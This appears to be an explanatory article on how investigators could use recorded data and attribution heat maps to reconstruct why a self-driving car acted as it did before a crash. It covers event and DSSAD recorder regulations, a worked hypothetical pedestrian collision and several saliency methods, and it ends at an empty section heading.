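# Using recorded attributions to reconstruct a self-driving car's decision after a crash

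## The decision to be explained and the questions investigators ask

A self-driving car is driven by an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged. Much of the software consists of neural networks, which are large sets of numerical settings that engineers fit to recorded examples of driving instead of writing rules by hand. After an ordinary crash, the police can ask the driver what they saw and why they did not brake sooner. If nobody was at the wheel, investigators have to work from the scene, whatever the car stored, and perhaps a witness or a security camera. How much can they learn from the car's stored records about why it acted as it did?

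The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency that sets technical standards, illustrates the difficulty with the "Molly problem". *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) describes the case: a girl called Molly is crossing a road alone when an unoccupied self-driving car hits her, and there are no eyewitnesses. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) reports a survey of 296 people about this case, in which 97% expected the car's software to be aware of the collision. The paper also divides the inquiry into stages. Before the impact, did the car keep to the speed limit, detect Molly and brake? At the impact, did it detect the collision and stop? Afterwards, did it alert the emergency services? A log with accurate times could answer most of these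 questions, but it is much less likely to show why a car that did detect Molly braked when it did and not a second earlier.

### From camera image to brake command

In the conventional modular design, separate stages pass results to one another. Cameras, often together with radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), take measurements many times a second. Perception turns these into a list of objects, each with a type, position and speed. Prediction estimates each moving object's likely path over the next few seconds. Planning chooses the car's trajectory, a series of positions and speeds that keeps clear of those paths, and control converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) counts prediction as part of perception and adds further layers, among them localisation, which places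 the car on a map, and system management, which includes data logging.

This design helps investigators because a person can read what passes between the stages. If the object list contains no pedestrian, the fault lies in perception or in the sensors. If the pedestrian is in the list but the predicted path runs along the kerb, the fault lies in prediction. An early error affects every later stage, but the log shows where it began. *ACAV* (2024) describes a tool that automates this search. The tool discards the parts of an accident recording unrelated to the crash, picks out the safety-critical frames and looks for five types of causal fault in the logged map, perception, prediction and planning messages. Its developers built it for Apollo 7.0, an open-source modular driving system, and the SVL simulator. It needs no access to the inner workings of any network.

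An end-to-end model has no such hand-overs. One trained network turns sensor data into a planned path or control commands, and the data passed between its layers consists of long lists of numbers whose meaning emerged in training. The readable material is the images that went in and the trajectory that came out. A model that outputs steering and braking directly leaves even less to read, since there is no plan to compare with the command. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, recalls in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that Tesla used to work on a modular approach because it was "so much easier to debug", but gave it up because human values proved hard to write down as code.

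Cars on the road do not divide neatly into these two types. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, points out in the same article that "end-to-end" properly describes a way of training, in which error signals run back through the whole network, and that such a network can still have modules. Waymo's own system, for example, has several components, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). The first fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects, descriptions of the scene and "embeddings", which are learned lists of numbers. The second, a model trained on both images and language, interprets unusual scenes. A decoder uses the outputs of both to predict what other road users will do and to generate trajectories, which a separate validation layer then checks.

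Waymo presents this layout as a safety advantage. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that decisions in pure end-to-end systems are hard to understand, and in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, warns about competitors' growing reliance on them. Waymo has a commercial interest in saying so, though Elluswamy's remark about debugging supports the same view. The layout does leave more to log: the object list, the trajectory, and whether the validation layer accepted it. A pedestrian in the object list is good evidence that the first component registered a pedestrian, but because the decoder receives the embeddings as well as the objects, it is much weaker evidence that the decoder used that information when it chose a trajectory.

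### What an attribution would add

An attribution gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to one chosen output of a model. For a driving network, the parts are usually pixels or patches of a camera image. The chosen output, here called the explained output, must be a single number, such as the score for "pedestrian" at some spot in the image or the strength of a braking command. A heat map, or saliency map, shows these scores as colours over the image. Many methods work backwards through the network from the output to the pixels, as *Explainability* (Omeiza and Kunze) describes. Others hide parts of the image and measure how much the output changes.

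A trajectory consists of many numbers, so an analyst has to reduce it to one before computing attributions. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, did this for three end-to-end research models that plan from six cameras. They divided the images into patches, hid some of them, ran the model again and measured the distance between the new trajectory and the original. A patch scores highly if keeping it helps preserve the original plan and removing it changes the plan. These scores come close to answering an investigator's question about which things in view the plan depended on.

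A recorded attribution is one that the car computes and stores while driving. It comes from the same run that ended in the crash, but it uses computing power on board, and somebody must decide in advance which output to explain. For a recomputed attribution, an analyst runs a stored copy of the model on the stored images in a laboratory after the crash. The analyst can choose any output to explain and take as long as the method requires, but the images and the exact version of the model must have survived, and the rerun must reproduce what happened on the road.

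Atakishiyev and colleagues propose that cars keep a history of actions paired with explanations for accident inspectors to read. Omeiza and Kunze quote a broader recommendation from Britain's National Physical Laboratory that investigators should be able to question automated decision-making systems after an incident, and that cars should store key data from before, during and after it. Neither text reports a crash resolved this way, and no published crash investigation appears to have relied on an attribution.

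This research is new. *TuringPAI* (2026), which includes heat maps for planned trajectories across seven camera views, describes such maps as "less explored" in the evaluation of driving models that combine vision, language and action. Yang and colleagues tested whether the pattern of attribution scores can warn of a bad plan. Simple statistics of the scores ranked a plan that would have hit something above one that would not about 77 times in 100. That is well above chance, but models proposed these plans for recorded scenes, and no car drove them. Related work that looks for the causes of a failure without examining the system's internals has not yet been tested on the road either. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) tests its method in two driving simulators.

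### Three inquiries into one crash

What counts as an explanation of a self-driving car's decision depends on who is investigating. On 23 January 2026, an unoccupied Waymo robotaxi struck a nine-year-old who had run out between stopped vehicles near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. Two federal agencies opened inquiries with different aims.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes to prevent similar ones. Its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), says the agency intends to determine the probable cause and issue safety recommendations. The NTSB does not assign blame. The federal regulation on its investigations, reproduced in FindLaw's *Nature of investigation*, describes them as fact-finding proceedings that have no adverse parties and are not meant to determine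 anyone's rights or liabilities. Waymo and the local police are both parties to the investigation of the student pedestrian collision. Waymo's involvement makes sense because, as Fernández Llorca and colleagues note, investigators often need the manufacturer's help to obtain recorded data and specialised software to interpret it.

So far the NTSB has cited only video, from a school security camera and from the car. The video shows the car braking and hitting the child. The public has only Waymo's account of when the car detected the child. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that its technology detected the child "immediately" as the child began to emerge, and that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. A logged object list with times could confirm or refute the claim about detection without a heat map.

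The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, wants to know whether the product has a defect. In its opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles, the agency asks whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children nearby. The decision to be explained is therefore the car's approach speed, which it had settled on while the child was still out of sight. Even a good heat map for the braking command would not explain that speed. An analyst would have to explain the speed planned several seconds earlier and look at whether the double-parked cars, the crossing guard or the other children affected it.

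A court asks who is liable. It hears opposing parties, each with reasons to favour one reading of the log, and applies a standard of proof. Fernández Llorca and colleagues warn that a finding of probable cause in a crash investigation is not the same as the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a criminal prosecution requires. Many disputes end before a ruling. *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving* (Chen, 2026) reports the settlement of one such suit, over a death in Arizona in 2023. Full Self-Driving required human supervision at that time, so there was a driver to question, which there would not be in a suit over an empty robotaxi.

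### An imagined crash

A single invented case makes it easier to compare what different records can show. An empty robotaxi is travelling along a city street at 45 km/h (12.5 m/s). A pedestrian pushing a bicycle is crossing ahead, visible to the car's cameras from 35 m away. The car holds its speed until it is 11 m from the pedestrian, then brakes hard at 6 m/s².

The distance a car needs to stop is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration, which here is 12.5² / (2 × 6), or 13 m. The car had 11 m, so it reaches the pedestrian at √(12.5² − 2 × 6 × 11), or 4.9 m/s (about 18 km/h). Both figures are simplified by assuming that the brakes act at once and the pedestrian stays in the car's path.

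| Distance to pedestrian | Time since pedestrian became visible | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 35 m | 0 s | Pedestrian comes into view |
| 13 m | 1.76 s | Last point at which braking would avoid a collision |
| 11 m | 1.92 s | Car begins to brake |
| 0 m | 3.18 s | Impact at about 18 km/h |

The car had 1.76 seconds in which to start braking and missed the deadline by 0.16 seconds. At least three accounts fit these numbers.

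- The missed-pedestrian account: the network did not detect the pedestrian until the car was almost on top of them, perhaps because the bicycle broke up the familiar outline of a person on foot.
- The no-crossing account: the network detected the pedestrian early but predicted that they would stop or turn away, and so planned no braking.
- The late-command account: the network planned to brake in time, but the command reached the brakes late. A delay of 0.16 seconds would be enough.

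All three accounts are consistent with the same speed curve, braking and injury. The remedies differ: more training examples of people pushing bicycles, a better model of how they move, or a repair to the timing of the software or hardware. If one company supplied the network and another the brakes, the choice of account may also determine which company pays.

In a modular system, the log should distinguish these three explanations. An investigator would check whether the object list contained a pedestrian one second after they came into view, where the predicted path led, when the first trajectory with braking appeared, and how long the brakes took to follow. With an end-to-end model that outputs a trajectory, the late-command explanation is still easy to test, because the plan would show the car slowing before the car did. The log can't distinguish the other two, because under both it contains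 a plan that keeps its speed until 11 m and no readable intermediate outputs.

An attribution might not show whether the network missed the pedestrian. Suppose an analyst takes the image from 20 m, hides the pedestrian, reruns the model and finds that the planned trajectory does not change. The pedestrian's score is then close to zero, as one would expect if the network never registered the pedestrian or if it registered them and treated them as irrelevant. A high score would be more informative. If hiding the pedestrian shifted the plan, for instance because the car had been leaving a little more room on that side, the missed-pedestrian account would be hard to defend, provided that the score reflects what the network used.

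## What self-driving cars are required to record

An analyst can hide the pedestrian in a camera image only if the car stored that image. Before 2026, no United Nations vehicle regulation required manufacturers to keep camera images of a crash. The older rules deal with how hard the car hit something and whether a person or the system was driving.

### Crash recorders

An event data recorder (EDR) stores a few seconds of vehicle data around a crash. It usually sits in the airbag control unit and overwrites its memory until a trigger makes it keep the latest readings. Under UN Regulation No. 160, which covers passenger cars and light vans, triggers include a change of speed of more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, the firing of an airbag, and the firing of a device that protects people outside the car, such as a bonnet that lifts to cushion a pedestrian. The EDR then keeps about five seconds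 of speed, accelerator and brake readings from before the crash, along with seat-belt status, airbag timing and the change of speed during the impact. The regulation excludes location, date, time and any information about the driver from the recorded data.

The US rule, 49 CFR Part 563, does not require manufacturers to fit an event data recorder (EDR), but any EDR they do fit must meet a common standard with a very similar trigger. The rule originally required five seconds of pre-crash data at two readings a second. In December 2024, NHTSA amended it to require 20 seconds at ten readings a second.

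An EDR would probably save no data from the imagined crash. Braking at 6 m/s² takes 0.9 m/s off the car's speed in 150 milliseconds. If the car weighs 2,000 kg and the pedestrian and bicycle together weigh 90 kg, hitting them at 4.9 m/s takes off roughly another 0.2 m/s. The total is about 4 km/h, half the trigger threshold. Deploying a pop-up bonnet would also trigger the EDR, but many cars have none, and 18 km/h may be too slow to set one off. Chen and Hynd (2025) note in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* that EDRs typically record only crashes severe enough to deploy the airbags, so a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist may leave no record. Even if the EDR did save data, it would show a car that held its speed and then braked, which fits all three accounts of the crash.

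### Who was in control

The data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) records what the automated driving system was doing, but stores no images. It first appeared in UN Regulation No. 157 of 2020, on automated lane-keeping systems, which drive on motorways while a person stays ready to take over. Investigators first need to know whether the system or the person was driving, so the DSSAD logs events: the system switching on or off, a request for the person to take over, the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre, a detected collision, and a serious fault.

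The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies the same design to fully automated vehicles. It lists 17 kinds of occurrence, including a request to a remote operator, the start of emergency operation and a detected collision. For each one, the car must record a flag, the date, the time, the GPS position and, "as appropriate", a reason. The software version running at that moment must also be identifiable, so an analyst can tell which model to look for. The regulation does not require anyone to keep a copy of that model. IEEE 7001, a voluntary transparency standard, goes further on this point.

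Each timestamp must be accurate to within one second. That is enough to establish that the system was driving when the car hit the pedestrian, but far too coarse to test the late-command account, where the dispute is over 0.16 seconds. When several entries share a timestamp, the record must show their order but need not show the interval between them.

The "reason" field comes closest to explaining the car's decision, but it only gives reasons for events in the log, and the disputed decision concerns a period when no event occurred. An entry might state that emergency operation began because a collision was imminent, but it would not explain why the car continued at 45 km/h until then.

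The regulation also sets performance tests, which a regulator can apply without knowing why a car acted as it did. When driving at up to 60 km/h, the system must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. If the pedestrian in the imagined crash was walking that slowly and nothing blocked the view, the car failed to meet this standard whichever of the three accounts is true. But the event log doesn't record the pedestrian's speed or the view from the car.

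The rules on preserving the log are more detailed:

- **Overwriting.** When the memory is full, the oldest entries go first. The regulation recommends room for 2,500 timestamps, which it equates to six months of use.
- **Surviving the crash.** In cars and vans, the data must remain retrievable after an impact as severe as those in the UN's standard crash tests. Buses and lorries can meet the rule with a shock test and a protected mounting. Retrieval must also work when the vehicle's main power supply has failed.
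- **Reading the log.** An investigator must be able to read the data through the standard diagnostic port, and the manufacturer must provide instructions.
- **Linking it to the EDR.** If the EDR triggers, the port must also give access to the flags from at least the 30 seconds before. This extract leaves out dates, times and anything that identifies the vehicle or its owner, and gives each flag's distance in time from the trigger instead.
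- **Tampering.** The car must have "adequate protection" against manipulation, such as erasure of the data, for example through an anti-tampering design.

The tampering rule is the vaguest of these. It does not require a digital signature or any other way for an outsider to check that a file is the one the car wrote. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation in March 2026. It mainly added requirements for automated valet parking and did not change the data rules.

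### What collision investigators asked for

Chen and Hynd, of Britain's Transport Research Laboratory (TRL), worked out what a fuller DSSAD should record. TRL carries out forensic collision investigations for research and legal claims. The UK Department for Transport commissioned the study and submitted its results to the UN working group on recorders.

The team first listed data already available inside an automated vehicle that might be useful after an incident. TRL's collision investigators helped sort the list into "must haves" and "nice to haves". For each priority item, the team drafted a specification that weighed investigators' needs against the recording burden on manufacturers, and it reviewed international standards to confirm that cars could supply the data. It also developed a framework for interpreting the different kinds of data together. The team then used worked examples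 of plausible incidents to explain why each item was necessary. Because these incidents are invented, they show that an item could help, but not how often investigators of real crashes would need it.

The record has two parts. Time-stamped flags show whether the ADS was in control, whether it asked a person to take over, when it began an emergency manoeuvre, and whether it detected a collision or a severe failure. When a triggering event occurs, the DSSAD also stores time series, which are repeated readings of the same quantities. These cover the operator's status and control inputs, the operating environment, faults, and the system's use of lights, signals and brakes. Chen and Hynd write that the time series should make it possible to answer "what happened?" and "how did the ADS respond?"

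The data they name cover the car's surroundings and actions, but include no predicted path or planned trajectory. Planning data would also be hard to standardise, because manufacturers represent plans in different ways, and an end-to-end model that outputs steering and braking directly has no plan to record. The omission matters because, in a modular system, the predicted path is the best evidence for or against the no-crossing account. A regulator could still use the record as Chen and Hynd intend, to compare the car's behaviour with the performance its manufacturer promised. The record would show that the car braked too late, and perhaps that it had detected the pedestrian in time, but not what the system predicted the pedestrian would do.

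### The 2026 regulations

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved the first global rules for automated driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules are set out in two texts because they operate under two treaties. Regulation No. 185 is for countries whose authorities approve a type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 can also serve countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

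Neither text binds anyone yet. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the contracting parties six months to object to Regulation No. 185. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, it will count as adopted and enter into force on the same day at the end of January 2027. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 has legal effect only where a country writes it into its own law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), countries in the treaty should start that process, but a country that finds it cannot adopt the text may give written notice of the reason.

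The two layers of the TRL advice also appear in the UN's guidance on the DSSAD. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that catalogues UN vehicle-regulation papers, summarises this guidance in *DSSAD guidance document*. According to the summary, the recorder must log time-stamped events such as activation, fallback responses and departures from the conditions the system was designed for. It must also store time series, including vehicle dynamics and sensor information, around a trigger such as a collision. The UN's expert group on recorders approved definitions for detected objects in February 2026, according to its meeting notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026).

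The biggest change is a correction to the draft, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), that made visual images mandatory from 7 seconds before the triggering event to 7 seconds after it. A parallel amendment, also listed there, put the same interval into the global technical regulation.

A list of detected objects omits any pedestrian the network missed, so an investigator with only the list could not tell a missed pedestrian from an empty road. An image shows who was visible, and the investigator can compare it with the list to find what the system overlooked.

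In the imagined crash, the pedestrian appeared 3.18 seconds before the impact. If the impact is the trigger, the seven seconds of images begin almost four seconds before the pedestrian came into view, when the car was more than 80 m away. Seven seconds would leave less margin in the Santa Monica collision, where NHTSA's question concerns the approach speed. A car travelling at 17 mph covers about 53 m in that time, so the images might show the double-parked cars and the crossing guard, but not necessarily the moment when the system set its speed.

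Storage is one reason to keep images only around a trigger. Suppose a car has six cameras, each taking ten two-megapixel colour images a second. Without compression, 14 seconds of images fill about 5 gigabytes, and an hour would fill 1.3 terabytes. Compression cuts these figures sharply but alters the pixels, and recomputing an attribution requires the images the network received. A compressed view from one camera could show an investigator the road but be useless for running the model again. Many driving models also use several cameras, lidar or radar, and information carried over from earlier moments.

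### Triggers and custody

The time series is recorded only if a trigger occurs, and the main trigger is a collision that the car detects. If the car hits someone lightly and the ADS does not detect it, the record may contain no images. Crashes in which perception failed most completely could therefore leave the least data.

*Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), a paper from the vehicle makers' and suppliers' associations OICA and CLEPA, argues that some of the events that now trigger recording in lorries are unreliable signs of a crash. Sudden deceleration, for example, is too sensitive a trigger if the vehicle has to store time series over several months. The associations favour triggering on a detected collision, with either the restraint system or a new independent sensor as a second trigger. They represent the companies that would pay for the recording, but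 filling the memory with ordinary hard stops would not help investigators either.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, DSSAD data must be readily retrievable, whether stored in the car or elsewhere, through an electronic interface that follows a publicly available standard. For data on a company's servers, protection against tampering depends more on the company's access controls and copies than on a sealed box. As of February 2026, the expert group had not decided whether storage must resist fire. It plans a proposal on the survival of EDR data for April 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

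### What the new record could settle

If the car in the imagined crash detects the impact, and its time series contain the detected objects, the system's braking requests and the car's deceleration, then the record will differ depending on which of the three accounts is true.

| Account | Pedestrian among detected objects | System requests braking | Car slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | Only from about 11 m | At about 11 m | At about 11 m |
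| No crossing | From well before 13 m | At about 11 m | At about 11 m |
| Late command | From well before 13 m | At 13 m or earlier | At about 11 m |

This is a large improvement on the EDR if the readings come often enough. A delay of 0.16 seconds could fall between readings taken twice a second, but would span one or two readings at ten a second.

The hardest explanation to confirm is still that the system predicted the pedestrian would stop or turn away. An analyst could infer this from a record showing that the system detected the pedestrian and did not command braking. But the record would look the same if the system had predicted the crossing correctly and either misjudged the car's stopping distance or given too much weight to a smooth ride. Without a predicted path or a plan in the record, the analyst could not tell which had happened.

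The record may be even less informative for an end-to-end model. Some of these models produce an object list for training or display, but the planning part of the network may not use it. Others produce no list, so the record contains nothing about detected objects and again can't show whether the car missed the pedestrian or detected them but did not predict a crossing. An attribution could add information here, if the stored images are good enough to compute one.

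The UN working groups are aware of the problem. In October 2026 Japan presented a paper that, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, lists limited visibility into decisions, poor reproducibility and difficulty with root-cause analysis after accidents among the concerns about end-to-end systems. Japan proposes to identify the issues first, then discuss possible requirements specific to such systems, and only then consider amendments. A new working group, due to meet for the first time in The Hague on 7 December 2026, takes over the DSSAD rules and has until January 2029 to deliver draft proposals. Under its terms of reference, the rules should be performance-based and technology-neutral. A duty to store attributions would be hard to reconcile with those terms, since it would apply only to systems built on trained models and would prescribe a method.

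### Near misses

A near miss can reveal the same weakness as a crash without injuring anyone, but a collision trigger doesn't detect it. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed a DSSAD trigger based on time to collision. GlobalAutoRegs lists the proposal paper beside a position paper on the idea from OICA and CLEPA. Time to collision is the distance to another road user divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In the imagined crash it was 2.8 seconds when the pedestrian appeared and 0.88 seconds when the car began to brake.

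The Commission returned to the subject in October 2026 with research on indicators of risk, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises. The researchers used SHRP2, a large American study of people driving their own cars, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. They scored how well each indicator separated crashes from normal driving, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832. These are good results for human driving, but they do not show how often a trigger based on either indicator would fire needlessly in a robotaxi.

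Even with better thresholds, a near-miss trigger will not fire for a pedestrian the car has failed to detect if the car calculates time to collision only from the objects it detects. Such a trigger would record cases of poor prediction and late braking, but not the closest calls caused by poor perception.

### National rules and voluntary logs

Since 2021, section 1g of Germany's road traffic act has required the keeper of an autonomous vehicle to store data when a conflict occurs, particularly an accident or near-accident. The keeper must also store data after an unplanned lane change or an intervention by the technical supervisor, a person who oversees the vehicle from outside. The data include position, speed, acceleration, weather, software status and commands sent to the vehicle, but not what the system perceived. China's mandatory standard GB 44497-2024, in effect since January 2026,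 sets technical requirements for a dedicated recorder in vehicles with automated driving systems.

The United States has no equivalent. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry in Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The NTSB then recommended that the Department of Transportation define the data needed to understand crashes involving automated control, and that NHTSA require new vehicles to record it in a form investigators can readily obtain. The NTSB repeated its call in 2020. NHTSA is now updating its guidance on automated driving, which may include a chapter on data capture and reporting, but according to GlobalAutoRegs the guidance is voluntary and the comment period runs until July 2027.

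None of these rules, national or international, requires a car to record an attribution or any other explanation of a model's output.

Companies log much more than the law requires because they need the data to train and debug their systems. The Apollo messages that the ACAV tool searches are one such engineering log, containing objects, predicted paths and plans. Waymo's statement that its car detected the child in Santa Monica "immediately" must also be based on the company's own records, since no US rule required it to store a detection time. SAE International, an engineering body, publishes a recommended practice for such loggers, J3197, but companies don't have to follow it. The data that survives a crash in the United States therefore depends largely on what each company chooses to log and how long it keeps the data, and no company appears to have announced that its cars record attributions.

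## How an attribution is computed and stored

An attribution method takes a trained network, an input x and the output to be explained, f. It scores each part of the input, x₁, x₂ and so on, which can be pixels, patches or whole objects. Methods probe the network in different ways, so they can give the same pedestrian different scores without any of them being wrong.

Suppose a car's braking score is f = min(1, x₁ + x₂), where x₁ = 1 if a pedestrian is visible and x₂ = 1 if the bicycle they are pushing is visible. Both are visible, so the sum is 2, but the score is capped at 1. Either one alone would have produced full braking.

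### Three methods and one braking score

A plain gradient measures how quickly the output changes when one part of the input changes very slightly:

aᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

Software computes the gradient with one forward pass, which runs the network from image to output, and one backward pass, which calculates the slopes for all the pixels at once. In the example, both gradients are 0 because making the pedestrian slightly fainter still leaves the sum well above the cap of 1. Smooth curves can have nearly the same problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of 1 − e^(−5x), which climbs from 0 to 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at x = 1. When a network's confidence is already very high, the gradient can therefore be close to zero even for the strongest evidence.

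Occlusion hides a patch p, runs the network again and records the drop in the output:

aₚ = f(x) − f(x with p replaced)

If the analyst hides only the pedestrian, the bicycle keeps the score at 1, so the pedestrian's attribution is 0. The bicycle's attribution is 0 for the same reason. Hiding both lowers the score from 1 to 0, but an analyst who hides one object at a time will miss this drop.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compare the image with a baseline x′ that stands for "nothing there". The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real image and accumulates the gradients on the way:

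aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α is the fraction of the way travelled. From a baseline of zero, the sum x₁ + x₂ reaches 1 at the halfway point. Each gradient is 1 before that point and 0 after it, so the pedestrian and the bicycle each score 0.5. The scores satisfy completeness, meaning that they add up to the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline, which is 1 here.

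| Method | Pedestrian | Bicycle | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | Would braking change if this became slightly fainter? |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | Would braking change if this alone were missing? |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | What share of the braking, compared with an empty scene, goes to this? |

All three answers are correct. In this example, the pedestrian alone would have been enough to stop the car, so it would be wrong to read a score of 0 as "the network ignored the pedestrian".

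The 0.5 also depends on the baseline. If the baseline already contains the bicycle, the braking score is 1 throughout and both scores fall to 0. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black baseline. Sarpong and Commey consider an all-zero baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average one. Their objection holds in at least one case that matters on the road. With a black baseline, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is close to zero for any dark pixel, so a pedestrian in black clothes at night scores almost nothing, however strongly the network reacted to them. Sundararajan and colleagues also advise checking that the output at the baseline is near zero, but a driving model might brake when shown a black image.

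Software approximates the integral with a sum over a fixed number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually come within 5% of the true value, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend adding up the scores, comparing the total with f(x) − f(x′), and using more steps if the two don't match.

### Methods that read the layers

A convolutional network passes an image through a series of layers. Each layer produces feature maps, which are grids showing where some learned pattern occurs, and the grids usually get coarser with depth. *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a method that works on the last of these layers. For each feature map Aₖ, it averages the gradient of f over all positions to get a weight wₖ, and then computes

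map = max(0, Σ wₖAₖ)

Software stretches the result to the size of the image. The method takes about as much computation as a plain gradient and produces smooth blobs instead of speckle. But taking the maximum with zero removes negative values, so anything in view that counted against braking appears blank. According to Sarpong and Commey, the averaging can also produce maps that do not reflect the prediction, and a later variant, HiResCAM, drops it for that reason.

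Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, describe a faster method that they built as a debugging tool for networks that steer cars. It works as follows:

1. During the normal forward pass, keep the feature maps of every convolutional layer and average those of each layer into a single grid.
2. Enlarge the deepest grid to the size of the grid before it.
3. Multiply the two grids cell by cell.
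4. Repeat until the grid is as large as the image, then rescale the values to run from 0 to 1.

Computing a map this way took 2.0 milliseconds per image on a laptop graphics chip, compared with 24.6 for layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that passes the output's value back through the network. Bojarski and colleagues tested it on networks that predicted a steering angle from one central camera. The maps highlighted lane markings, although the training data contained only images and steering angles. When the left-hand marking vanished between two frames, the highlight moved to the right-hand one. In another image, the map highlighted other cars but not the lane markings. The team judged the maps largely by eye because there was no standard measure.

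Grad-CAM would be coarse on the same networks. Their last convolutional layer is a single row of cells, 17 wide in the larger network, so a Grad-CAM map from that network would divide the road into 17 vertical strips and give no information about height.

VisualBackProp avoids that coarseness, but its four steps do not use f. The method ignores the fully connected layers at the end of the network, which turn the features into a command. According to *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021), the map may therefore not show the region that really contributes to the output. A network with separate steering and braking outputs would also get the same map for both. In the imagined crash, the map might highlight the pedestrian because the convolutional layers responded to them, even if the final layers gave that response no weight in the plan. Such a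 map would be evidence against the missed-pedestrian account but would not rule out either of the other two.

Attention weights have a similar limitation. A transformer, the type of network behind many recent driving models, divides its input into patches and calculates weights for how much each patch should draw on every other patch. The forward pass produces these weights, so they require no extra computation. A technique called attention rollout combines them across layers by multiplying the matrices (A + I)/2, where A holds one layer's weights and I represents what each patch passes on unchanged. This formula also contains no f. Sarpong and Commey cite work showing that quite different attention weights can lead to nearly the same prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues add that in a network with memory, information can reach the output without passing through attention.

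### Explaining an object detector in real time

An object detector outputs many boxes, each with a class and a score, and an analyst can explain any one of those scores. *Explainable AI for Object Detection from Autonomous Vehicles* (Hogan, 2025) adapts Grad-CAM to the YOLOv5 detector. The user picks the class before the run. A second version restricts the calculation to individual boxes to give one map per detected object.

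Other explainers use only the detector's inputs and outputs. D-RISE covers the image with random masks, runs the detector on each masked copy, and adds up the masks to form a saliency map, weighting each mask by how closely the resulting detection matches the original. With a thousand masked copies per image, this is far too slow for a moving car. *Real-Time Incremental Explanations for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Calderón-Peña, Chockler and Kelly, 2024) therefore presents INCX, a tool that runs D-RISE only on the first frame. INCX then tracks the object's box from frame to frame and shifts and scales the existing map to fit.

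Calderón-Peña and colleagues describe INCX as a hundred times faster than D-RISE. They tested three detectors on four sets of driving video, using a data-centre graphics processor. D-RISE took 40 to 277 seconds and INCX took 1.06 to 38.84 seconds. INCX was 6 to 160 times faster, but more than 100 times faster in only one of the twelve combinations. Their results don't make clear whether these times are per frame or per clip. A car processing ten frames a second has 0.1 seconds for each. INCX was too slow for this in every combination if the times are per frame, but fast enough in ten of the twelve if they cover a whole clip of 100 or 404 frames.

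The way INCX saves time is a bigger problem for a crash record than its speed. It assumes that the map moves with the object, so if the network switched from relying on the pedestrian's legs to relying on the bicycle wheel, the shifted map would not show the change. It also assumes that the object is rigid and does not rotate, which is not true of a walking person. As a safeguard, INCX hides all but the highest-scoring pixels in every frame and checks that the detector still finds the object. The regions it extracts this way are sufficient for the detection but often differ from those D-RISE extracts, with the two sharing on average only 33% to 71% of their combined area. INCX also produces no map for a pedestrian the detector never finds.

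A map of a detection also does not explain the driving decision. *XAI-Interpreter* (2025) presents a module, tested so far only in simulation, that applies Grad-CAM to a detector fed by front and rear cameras. The module is meant to highlight what influenced the car's decisions, but the maps explain only why the detector reported a car or a person. It also gives each nearby road user an attention score between 0 and 1, calculated from its size, speed, position and orientation. These scores take up almost no storage space, but they estimate how much a road user ought to matter, not how the driving model responded to it.

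### Choosing the output before the crash

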